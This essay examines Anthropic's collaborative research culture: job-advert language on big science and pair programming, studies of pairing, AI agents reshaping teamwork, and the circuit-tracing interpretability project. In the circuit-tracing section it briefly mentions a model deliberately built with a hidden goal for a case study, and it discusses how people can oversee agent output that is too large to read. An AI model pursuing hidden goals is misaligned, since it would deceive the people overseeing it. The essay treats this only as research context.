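# Pair programming and large team projects in Anthropic's research culture

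## What Anthropic tells candidates about working together

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models and researches how to make AI systems safe. It is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to making money.

In its job advertisements, Anthropic is unusually definite about how AI research should work. It tells applicants that the most important research will be "big science", and that it works as one team on a few large projects. In many of the technical advertisements, it also says it wants people who enjoy pair programming. Because this is recruiting copy, it shows what Anthropic wants applicants to believe and whom it hopes to attract, but it is much weaker evidence of how employees work day to day.

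In pair programming, two people work on the same code together. Traditionally one types while the other checks and plans, and they swap regularly. Big science is research in which large teams share costly equipment and pursue a few common goals, as in particle physics. In its March 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic pointed out that training an AI system still cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and concluded that AI had a lot of room left to grow.

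In AI laboratories, research engineers traditionally build the systems, while research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments. At Anthropic the two jobs overlap heavily. Jones, an Anthropic engineer, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that the company drew no hard line between them. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks staring at learning curves (graphs of how a model improves during training), and one of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. He explained that researchers used to be able to make a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, but this stopped working once the prototype itself needed serious engineering.

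Anthropic still distinguishes between engineers and researchers in hiring, though. On its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, as of July 2025, the company gave both the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", but told engineers to apply as engineers because applicants tend to be strong in one field or the other and it had built separate interviews for each.

### The "How we're different" statement

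Anthropic's job advertisements have a standard passage near the end, under the heading "How we're different". A typical copy is in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*, a permanently open general advertisement for people who want to build large machine-learning systems.

The passage opens with the belief that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science". Read strictly, this is a forecast about only the most important research, and it leaves room for plenty of good work by small groups. Anthropic doesn't argue for the forecast in the advertisements, but the expensive shared equipment of big science would be GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. One of the sample projects for the Tokens job is scaling a single training job to thousands of them.

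Anthropic also tells candidates that it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". Taken literally, both halves of this claim are hard to reconcile with the rest of the advertisements. Applicants for the Tokens job are told that individual teams post their own openings and prefer people to apply to them directly. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advertisement for a group that studies risks from powerful future models, lists seven current topics for that group alone, from supervising models more capable than people to the possible welfare of models. It also names three other teams as frequent collaborators.

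A looser reading is more plausible. Anthropic has separate teams, but they share code, computing power and a goal, and someone who joins one team may well end up fixing another's problem. Consistent with this, Anthropic tells Tokens applicants that they will "touch all parts of our code and infrastructure". Outsiders can't tell from the advertisements how many "a few" is.

Academic readers will probably notice the preference for impact over "smaller and more specific puzzles" most, since many good papers solve small, specific puzzles. Anthropic says that impact here means progress towards "steerable, trustworthy AI". By that standard, an elegant result that changes nothing about how anyone builds or checks a model counts for little. The standard is demanding and also hard to apply, because somebody has to judge in advance which work will bring the goal closer.

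Anthropic also calls AI research an empirical science, with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. On this view, researchers learn about large models mostly by running experiments on them, and can't work out much from first principles. *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, an advertisement for the team that tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, compares the work to the biology or neuroscience of neural networks, done with "microscopes" that the team builds itself. Anthropic warns applicants that the science is messy and the first textbook is years away, and it wants people who like writing up their results even when they find nothing.

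Jones wrote in his post that experiments on real AI systems need custom software that runs from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. If he is right, the empirical method is itself a reason to work in teams, because one person can't write or maintain that much code. The statement doesn't make this connection.

Finally, Anthropic says that it holds frequent research discussions to make sure it is pursuing the highest-impact work, and "as such" greatly values communication skills. This request follows from the rest of the passage. If a group decides by discussion which few projects to pursue, people who can't explain why their idea deserves the effort have little influence over what they will work on next year.

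### How old the statement is

Anthropic's recruiters were talking about collaboration within months of the company's start. *Many open roles at Anthropic, please join us!* (Olsson, 2021), sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning that July, described "an explicitly collaborative approach to research". In a post that November, Jones gave only two hard requirements for engineers, which were to be a great software engineer and to be "easy to get on with". The second was his only social requirement, and he mentioned neither pair programming nor big science.

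The earliest trace of the full statement is in a copy of an Anthropic advertisement for a trust and safety engineer on the job board PromptHero. In September 2025, the board listed the advertisement as about two years old, which would date the statement to roughly 2023, though a repost is weak evidence of a date. Firmer evidence comes from Anthropic's own listings for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, which both contained the statement by April 2024.

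In those older copies, Anthropic also said that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both as needed. That sentence was gone from the Tokens advertisement by January 2026. Its removal is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its view, since elsewhere in current advertisements it still asks for people who see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin".

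Otherwise the text has barely changed, and it has spread well beyond research jobs. In July 2026 it appeared in Anthropic's *Startup Partnerships*, for a business role covering France and southern Europe. In October 2026 it appeared in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for a four-month fellowship aimed at philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy experts, below a notice that the policies that follow do not apply to the fellowship. Even in that copy, the earlier research that Anthropic lists as a guide to its directions is all work its staff did before the company existed.

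The statement's survival from 2024 to late 2026 is only modest evidence that Anthropic still organises itself this way, because companies can leave standard text unchanged for years. But somebody edited this passage at least once and kept the claims about big science and the single team.

### What different teams ask for

The lists of desired qualities higher up in each advertisement are more informative because they vary by team. The list for the Tokens job includes "Enjoy pair programming (we love to pair!)" and a request for people who pick up slack outside their job description. The words "we love to pair!" had already appeared in the April 2024 advertisement for Interpretability engineers. They also appear in *Research Engineer, Universes*, for a team that builds realistic training environments in which models practise long tasks. That list also includes "Operate with high agency" and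 good research taste, meaning sound judgment about which problems matter.

Anthropic's advertisements for Alignment Science don't mention pairing. In both the 2024 advertisement and the later one, Anthropic asks for people who "prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". Someone could code alone most afternoons and still meet this requirement, as long as the project belonged to several people and moved quickly. For Interpretability scientists, Anthropic uses the phrase "team science", which it explains as working together to make big discoveries, and also requires a strong personal record of research in some field.

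The model-building teams ask for both collaboration and independent work. In *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, for the team that develops the next generation of models, Anthropic seeks people who enjoy pair programming and are enthusiastic about an organisation that works as "a single, cohesive team". But they would also "independently lead small research projects" while collaborating on larger ones. *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, a May 2026 advertisement for a London team that studies how computing power turns into capability, lists the same two duties. Of all the advertisements, these perhaps give the most realistic picture of the work, with a few large shared projects and smaller pieces of research around them that each have one person in charge.

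Seven or eight advertisements are too few to establish a rule, such as that pairing goes with engineering and "team science" with science, and the Tokens job covers both titles anyway. The advertisements are all vague about practice. Anthropic always presents pair programming as something a candidate should enjoy, in a list with a heading such as "You may be a good fit if you", and never says how many hours a week a new engineer would spend at it, or with whom.

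Anthropic now says almost nothing about working together on its general careers page. In July 2025 it still said there that it worked as "a cohesive team that collectively forecasts the impact and tractability of research ideas". By January 1, 2026, it had replaced that page with a shorter one, *Shape how AI meets the world*, where as of November 2026 it mentioned neither pair programming nor big science.

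Seven company values remain, unchanged from the older page, and a few of them concern working together. Anthropic describes itself as a "high-trust, low-ego organization" in which everyone contributes regardless of role, and it says that a shared mission keeps competing goals from dividing people. Under "Do the simple thing that works", it says that it cares about the size of its impact and not the sophistication of its methods, which is close to the line about puzzles. Anthropic may have rewritten the page simply to serve applicants for policy and business jobs as well. Still, a candidate who read only the careers page would not learn that pairing or big science mattered to the company.

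### Who fits, and what the interviews can show

If the job advertisements are accurate, the work suits people who don't mind showing colleagues half-finished code and would rather support a large project than run a small one alone. It also helps to be willing to do dull jobs that are nobody's responsibility, and to be comfortable moving between building tools and interpreting results. Anthropic says that every member of the Interpretability team, for example, does both.

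The clearest mismatch is a researcher who wants to pick a question and pursue it for years without having to persuade colleagues that it is the right one. Even in a paid residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with applications due by 22 November 2026, residents will work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, matched to each resident's background and interests. Anthropic assigns these problems although it explained, when seeking applicants, that as models improve, the scarce skill in the field is increasingly setting a research agenda and telling which questions deserve the effort. There are good reasons to do so in a placement of six weeks to six months, so the residency tells us less about permanent jobs.

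For permanent staff the evidence is thinner. In an advertisement for research managers, Anthropic says the manager will partner "with a research lead on direction", which suggests that the leads mainly set the agenda. Its careers page promises engineers as much input into the company's direction as anyone else, though input isn't ownership. Someone who would be content to run a small project inside a larger plan should be fine on the Pre-training or Science of Scaling teams. Someone who just dislikes being watched while they type might be fine there too, depending on how much pairing the teams do. Anthropic gives candidates time to ask questions in the interview, which would be a good time to ask about pairing.

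The interviews Anthropic describes mostly measure what candidates can do on their own. In 2025, candidates worked in shared coding environments, talked through the problem and the trade-offs between approaches, and then had to write, run and debug their own solution. They shared their screens throughout and could look things up. The November 2026 page describes much the same process more briefly.

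The interview looks a little like pair programming, with one person typing and another watching, but the interviewer is there to judge. The candidate therefore wants to show their own ability and has almost no reason to hand over the keyboard. The interviewer can learn whether the candidate explains their thinking clearly and takes hints well, which is useful, but not whether they would still be pleasant to work with after three weeks on the same bug.

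Candidates work alone on take-home tests. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes one that the performance engineering team had used since early 2024, in which candidates speed up code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people completed it, and dozens of them now work at the company. Claude kept getting better at the test, so the team had to redesign it with each new model. Given the same time limit, Claude Opus 4 beat most human applicants.

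In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager at Anthropic, went further. He stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his own teams in October 2026 because he thought small coding challenges had been a weak but useful predictor of success and no longer predicted anything. His post also shows that Anthropic's messages about teamwork vary. Rieseberg admires "small groups and solo engineers" who skip the usual approvals by building a working prototype over a weekend. His examples come from product work, and the big-science statement may never have been meant to apply there.

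Other stages come closer to testing collaboration. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an externally hosted guide for candidates to its security teams, describes a final round that includes "team collaboration discussions", followed by reference checks. According to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job board's automatic summary, the residency process also ends with a reference check. Former colleagues can report how a person behaved over months, which an hour of coding can't show. A work trial would be better still. Anthropic's 2024 advertisements mentioned one as something that could affect the pay offered, but its later research advertisements omit that passage.

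An interviewer learns almost nothing just by asking candidates whether they like to collaborate. A commenter on Jones's post raised the general problem with another question, "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future", which Jones said he put to engineers he met. The commenter argued that once a company publishes a question, applicants will rehearse their answers and the company will end up selecting people who sound good. Jones replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves, and declined to say more about interview design, partly for the commenter's reasons. The same objection applies to "we love to pair!", because anyone who wants the job can say they love it too.

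Candidates therefore get mixed advice about collaboration. The advertisements call for collaborators, but the careers page tells people to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé, and candidates then take the coding interview alone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment.

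The two demands are compatible, since someone can be able to work alone but prefer to work with others. The more serious problem is that the hiring process measures the ability to work alone much better than the preference for teamwork. Anthropic can inspect a candidate's independent research and know who did it, but it has to learn whether the candidate likes teamwork from conversation or a reference.

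One item on the résumé list is better evidence than the others that a candidate can do the work the advertisements describe. Jones's test for engineers was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. To do that, a person has to find their way around a large body of other people's code and satisfy the maintainers who decide whether the change goes in. This is fairly close to the advertised work, and the change can be credited to a named individual.

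## Pair programming and how AI agents have changed it

Anthropic advertises for people who enjoy pairing, but its advertisements don't describe what a pair does. *On the Effectiveness of Pair Programming* calls the person at the keyboard the "driver" and the other the "navigator". A suspicious result is a good example of what a pair might work on, because in research, writing the code is often easier than deciding whether to believe its output.

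### A session on a suspicious result

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, have trained a model on some new data, and its score on a test of 1,000 programming problems has jumped from 61% to 74%. Ana, at the keyboard, opens the training data first, since that is what they changed. Ben asks whether anything else changed between the two runs. Ana remembers that a colleague updated the scoring script last week, so she spends ten minutes running the old model through the new script, and it scores 70%.

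Most of the gain therefore does not come from the data. They read the script together and find that it leaves out every problem where the model ran out of time, whereas the previous version marked them wrong. Once Ana fixes this, the new model scores 65%.

They swap roles, and Ben writes a check for test problems that have leaked into the training data, matching them by ID number. It finds none, and he is ready to move on. Ana, who helped assemble the data, points out that someone renumbered the problems in the spring, so the check would find nothing even if problems had leaked. Ben compares the text of the problems instead and finds 80 copies. Without those, the new model beats the old one by about one point, which could easily be chance.

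Neither mistake would have crashed a program. If Ben had misspelt a variable name, the program would have stopped and he would have found the error himself in a minute, but when a check wrongly finds nothing, nobody has a reason to look again. The driver is busy with the next line, so the navigator can more easily ask whether the whole approach makes sense.

Pairs can still miss things. If neither Ana nor Ben had known about the renumbering, both would have believed the wrong answer, perhaps more firmly than one person working alone. But Ben has now learned how the data is numbered, Ana has learned to check how a script treats timeouts, and either could do the other's part of the job alone.

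### What pairing costs

If a task takes one person 10 hours or a pair 6, the pair finishes four hours sooner but uses 12 person-hours, two more than the person working alone. Pairing then reduces total labour only if it saves more than two hours of later repair or teaching. Ana and Ben's session would do that if it stopped colleagues from spending a week building on a false result, but pairing on a routine plotting script probably wouldn't.

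Finishing sooner can also be useful, for example when other people are waiting for the answer. Otherwise, a pair has to finish in half the time one person would take to avoid using more working hours in total, not counting any time saved later. The invented figure of 6 hours is fairly close to that, and most real pairs in the experiments did worse.

### What the experiments found

The largest of them is *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), for which Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional Java consultants for one day each. The consultants came from 29 consultancies in Norway, Sweden and the UK. Of these consultants, 99 worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. Everyone made changes to either a simpler or a more complex version of the same system. The solo results came from an earlier experiment, so the consultants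 weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs.

Overall, the pairs were not significantly faster at solving the tasks correctly and did not produce a significantly larger share of correct solutions, but they used 84% more labour. Gómez, in *Pair Programming’s Impact on Effort*, puts the pairs' time saving at 8%, which matches the labour figure because two people who each work 92% of the solo time use 184% of the solo labour. At that rate, the 10-hour task would take a pair 9.2 hours, or 18.4 person-hours, and pairing would have to save more than 8.4 hours later on, rather than more than two, to make up for the extra labour.

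The results behind this average varied widely between programmers, though. The blog post *Pair Programming Benefits and Costs* notes that junior programmers produced significantly better work when they paired on complex tasks. In other conditions, any gain in quality took a lot of extra effort.

Results on speed vary across other experiments. In Gómez's experiment, pairs took 28% less time than people working alone, but the result was significant only at a looser threshold than researchers normally use. Of the earlier experiments he lists, one found that pairs took 52% less time, which meant they used slightly fewer total person-hours than individuals. Another, with 38 students, found that pairs were 7% slower on the whole task, though that difference could have been due to chance.

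*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. On average, pairing improved quality slightly and shortened tasks moderately, but took moderately more labour. Pairs tended to produce more correct work on complex tasks and to save time on simple ones. Results varied a lot between studies, and there were signs of publication bias. Studies that found no benefit may have been less likely to be published, in which case the true benefits are smaller than the averages. Three of the four authors had also run the 2007 experiment, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

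A one-day experiment may underestimate pairing, because people need time to get used to it. Vanhanen and Lassenius gave three pairing teams and two solo teams the same 400-hour project. Pairing took much more labour on the first tasks, but the difference was small on later ones. The pairing teams' code had fewer defects, but they tested the finished system less carefully and were less productive overall. With only five teams, one unusually good or bad team could account for much of these differences.

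None of these experiments tested research code. Pairs probably use more labour and make fewer mistakes on hard problems in research too, but the percentages are probably different. The experimenters knew what a correct solution looked like, whereas Ana and Ben had to work out whether 74% was correct. A mistake in research can also waste far more than the hours spent on the code, which favours pairing. But a training run can take days, and two people gain nothing by watching it together. Pairing makes most sense when they are designing the run and when they have to explain the result.

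### When the second person is an AI agent

AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A researcher can now pair with an agent without taking up a colleague's time. The case for pairing with a person therefore depends on what a colleague adds that the agent doesn't.

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared human pairs with people programming alongside GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that knowledge passed between the partners in both settings. So a programmer can learn from both assistants and colleagues. But if Ana works with an assistant instead of with Ben, Ben learns nothing about her data, and she is still the only person on the team who understands it.

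Disagreement is another. Pairing helped Ana and Ben because he doubted her first idea and she doubted his check. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour for decisions with more than one reasonable answer, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. People defer to confident colleagues too, so this doesn't show that an agent is a worse partner than a person. It does suggest that someone working with an agent can't rely on their own judgment for a second opinion.

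### Anthropic's 2025 survey

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 study of how agents were affecting the company's own staff. The study drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 records of work with Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

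About half said collaboration within their team hadn't changed. One engineer still met with people to share context and choose directions, and expected Claude to replace the work done alone. Others worked less with their colleagues and took questions to Claude first. One employee sent it 80 to 90% of their questions. Some liked not having to take up a colleague's time, while others missed being asked questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

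Agents also made some joint work easier. One engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now happen in a couple of hours with colleagues in the room giving feedback. This resembles pair programming in that the feedback is immediate.

Several people worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires coding skills that may fade from relying on it. When Claude writes the code, the person is always the navigator, whereas human pairs regularly swap roles so that both keep writing code. Some engineers had started doing occasional tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

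The sample was not random. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people across 20 teams, and it interviewed the first 53 who responded. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer, and the heaviest users may have had the least contact with colleagues. The answers also weren't anonymous, which could have discouraged complaints about the company's main product. These biases would skew the results in different directions, so "about half" is best read as showing that both experiences were common.

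### "A lonely experience"

By mid-2026, asking Claude first had become the official norm on at least one team. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, described how engineers who used to start by finding whoever wrote a piece of code now ask Claude, then consider whether they can automate the question. Fung couldn't recall a commit (a saved change to the code) made without Claude's help in the previous four months. People still review work where their expertise matters, such as security-sensitive code, while Claude handles style and catches bugs.

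Fung said on a podcast that the team felt work "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone spent so much time with their agents (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The company responded with hackathons and with pair programming lunches, where employees show each other how they use Claude Code. Fung considered both a success and said she learned something every time she watched someone work.

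An Anthropic spokesperson told Rogelberg that this was "an evolution of pair programming". The spokesperson said that pairs used to work through a tough problem together, and now they increasingly look at how a colleague uses the tools differently.

The lunches preserve the teaching that happens in pair programming, but not necessarily the checking. Someone who watches Ana instruct her agents over lunch may pick up a good technique without learning enough about her experiment to notice that the ID numbers have changed. The company also had to schedule the lunches, whereas two people who need each other to finish a task will pair without anyone arranging it. Still, Fung was describing a product team, and research teams may work differently.

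### The October 2026 workforce study

The fullest account of work inside Anthropic is a study that Wilmers and three colleagues wrote for the company. It draws on employment records, usage logs, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

By August 2026, agents that employees personally directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. One person can run many agents at once, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that agents did six times as much useful work. But engineers did make 5.1 times as many commits per person as in December 2025.

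The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but not about faults that engineers haven't noticed, such as an error in a scoring script. The researchers cautioned that the timing of adoption wasn't random, so the adopters may have differed in other ways.

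People can't check all this output by reading it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary on the study, cited its estimate that reading a week of agent output would take someone in engineering or research 424 hours, when a week has only 168. For most agent work, neither one person nor two can therefore act as a navigator who follows every line. Staff instead build tools to monitor agents, or have one agent review another's output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions.

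Meanwhile, the median employee's meeting time rose 20% in a year. Some of that reflects growth and more non-technical hiring, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which takes more discussion. This fits with Fung's account, because an engineer can attend many meetings and still do all their coding without a colleague.

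According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Agents can use a written discussion as context, but not what two people said to each other at a desk. If staff take this seriously, traditional pairing has a new disadvantage unless somebody writes down what the pair decided.

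Junior staff, who join to learn from colleagues, are also a smaller share of new hires. Between early 2025 and 2026, they fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of the technical workforce. The number of technical jobs kept growing during this time, and the company roughly tripled in size over the past year. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

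This weakens one of the better-supported reasons to pair, since the clearest gains in the 2007 experiment went to junior programmers on complex tasks. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. Hochstein also wondered whether the company would change its interviews to test for autonomy and judgment, which its hiring managers increasingly favour over technical specialism. But juniors have traditionally acquired judgment by working next to someone who has it.

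Outside researchers have questioned the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, quotes Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, who said the study came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to shift work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University said of the wider labour market that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared, and that some bosses credit AI for layoffs they might have made anyway.

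Posada's objection applies most to the productivity figures, which help sell the product, and less to the reports of longer meetings and more output than people can read, which don't. The explanation for the fall in junior hiring is harder to judge from outside, because a company that triples in size in a year might want experienced people regardless of what its agents can do.

### How often Anthropic's staff pair

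Anthropic has published no figure for how much its engineers pair program. The 2025 survey covered how people used Claude, and the interviews covered collaboration in general. Fung gave no attendance numbers for the lunches. The workforce study measured meetings, but two people can pair for an afternoon without putting it on a calendar, and a meeting between two engineers may involve no code.

Records of code changes wouldn't settle it either, since they often name only one of the two people, which also makes paired work hard to credit. The simplest way to find out would be to ask a random sample of staff how many hours they spent last week working with a colleague on the same code and, separately, how many they spent watching each other use agents.

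## Why Anthropic favours a few large projects, and what that costs

The argument for big science in AI probably starts with equipment, though Anthropic doesn't make this argument in its job advertisements. Experiments on the most capable models need thousands of chips and a lot of software, which a small group can't afford. A large team can make good use of that equipment because the work splits into specialised parts. Even a rich company has a limited number of chips and people, so it gets further by concentrating them on a few projects than by spreading them thinly across many.

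This argument is strong for training new models but weaker for safety research, much of which studies existing models.

### Training a model and studying one

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and can train a new model on all of them in a month. If it splits them evenly between ten groups, each group needs about ten months to train the same model. The groups could train smaller models instead, but ten weak models don't add up to a strong one. If the groups work on one model together, it benefits from all their improvements to the data, the model's design and the efficiency of the chips.

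The work also divides well into specialised parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Ismail, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) lists who did what in building language models meant to be easier to understand. Ismail led the design of the architecture and the training recipe. Madsen wrote the software for training across many machines, and Adebayo used it to write the pre-training package. Monson led the work on naming the concepts in the trained model. One person could still work on several parts, as Madsen did by also helping to run the computing cluster and design the software that serves the model to users. The team says that all its members gave repeated feedback on every component, so they still had to discuss the work they had divided.

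Much safety research needs far fewer people. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how language models recall facts. Chughtai proposed that four separate mechanisms contribute to recall, ran many of the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Cooney led one strand of the research, and Nanda suggested the topic and advised. They could study existing models, so they didn't have to train a large one first.

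Small projects like this still depend on large ones, because somebody has to train the models. Some risks may also appear only in the most capable models, whose internals companies usually keep private. But a researcher who needs access to such a model may not need 30 colleagues on the project. The cost of equipment is therefore a better reason to work at or partner with a large laboratory than to work in a large team.

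Whether to concentrate on a few projects also depends on how well anyone can predict which will succeed. Ten independent small projects, each with a 10% chance of an important result, have a 65% chance of producing at least one. A single project using the same resources would need a higher chance of success than that, or a much more valuable result, to be the better choice. Training a model is fairly safe by this standard, because researchers can often predict from smaller runs how much a larger one will help. Interpretability research is much less predictable.

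### The circuit-tracing project

Anthropic's Interpretability team published one of its largest projects in March 2025, as two long papers with the same 27 authors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following the steps a model takes to reach an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

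One of their examples was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this, or it could first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So Haiku was using the intermediate step, although they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside it.

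Before anyone could run that experiment, the team had to build the tool for it. A model's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using "features", many of which represent a single recognisable concept. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, reports that a simpler network of this kind fitted on one GPU in earlier work on small models. For commercial models, they had to spread it across many GPUs, which created a new set of engineering problems.

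Six team members, all among the 27 authors, wrote about better ways to train such networks in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of informal research notes. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Each chip stored some of the features, and the chips had to combine their predictions for every batch of data, so the engineers had to consider the connections between chips as well as the calculations on them.

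The team then needed a way to read the results. For each prompt, its software draws an "attribution graph" showing which features influenced which others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers wrote code to remove the less important ones and built an interactive interface for exploring the rest. With these tools, a trained person doing a case study could usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours when the method worked, though checking it took longer. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

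The contribution statements list methodology, infrastructure, the interface, case studies and writing separately, but some people worked in more than one of these areas. Lindsey was one of the six who wrote about training the networks and is also the first-named author of the Haiku study. The same eight people were the lead or core contributors to both papers.

The project also relied on people outside the team. The Pretraining and Finetuning teams trained the models, and the Systems team supported the computing cluster. For one of the case studies, Marks and Treutlein developed a model with a hidden goal. Another 35 people, including Chughtai and Nanda, reviewed a draft of the Haiku paper.

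### What a small group could not have done

The chips were probably not the main obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. That would cost about $11,500, assuming a rental price of $3 an hour. The Haiku transcoder had six times as many features and used about five times as much data. If Haiku were the same size as the open model, training its transcoder would have cost roughly 30 times as much, or about $350,000. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, and this estimate leaves out failed runs and salaries, so the real figure could be much higher. Still, a well-funded outside group could raise that amount.

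But money wouldn't have given that group access to Haiku's internals. The group would also have had to write all the software without knowing whether the method would work. Three people might have managed a version for a small open model, but they would have struggled to build the interface, scale up the training and complete about a dozen case studies in a reasonable time.

Once the method existed, small groups could use it. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making the graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside organisation. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, then worked together to replicate and extend the results, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

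In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) worked as a pair on automating the interpretation of attribution graphs. Birardi had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft, while Paulo helped with the methods, supervised and wrote the final draft. They didn't need a 27-person team, though they did have feedback from Ameisen and some donated computing power.

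Outsiders can now do some of the heavy engineering too. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion records of internal activity in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. As open models improve, access to a company's private models becomes a weaker reason to do this research at that company.

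Concentrating on one method also has a drawback if a better one comes along. Ameisen and colleagues expected that researchers would probably find better methods than cross-layer transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right basic concepts. Anthropic now says on its research page that the team's early work focused on mapping internal mechanisms, and it features a newer technique that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The earlier tools may have helped the team develop it. But while the basic concepts are unsettled, researchers have good reason to keep several small projects going, including some that look like puzzles.

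### Weinberg's worries about big science

Particle physics has a similar division of labour. Thousands of people may build and run a detector, while much smaller groups use its data to study particular questions. Physicists can often justify the expense in advance because they can work out from theory what energies to reach and what to look for. Interpretability researchers have much less theory to work from.

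In his 1961 essay *Impact of Large-Scale Science on the United States*, Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried that big science would bring too much publicity and too many administrators, and that scientists would start spending money instead of thought. He wanted to keep the largest projects mainly in national laboratories so that they would do less damage to universities.

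The worry about money applies easily to AI. A researcher with plenty of chips may run a bigger experiment when a cleverer small one would have answered the question. But big science can also make small experiments easier to run. In an advertisement for Interpretability engineers that mentions the circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic lists Garcon as a sample project. Garcon is a tool that gives researchers easy access to a model's internals. Anthropic also values experience designing code that lets anyone launch and analyse an experiment quickly. With tools like these, one person can test an idea in an afternoon without first persuading a large team.

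### What studies of team size found

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Team papers also received more citations than solo papers, and their advantage grew over time. By the end of the period, a team paper in these fields was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

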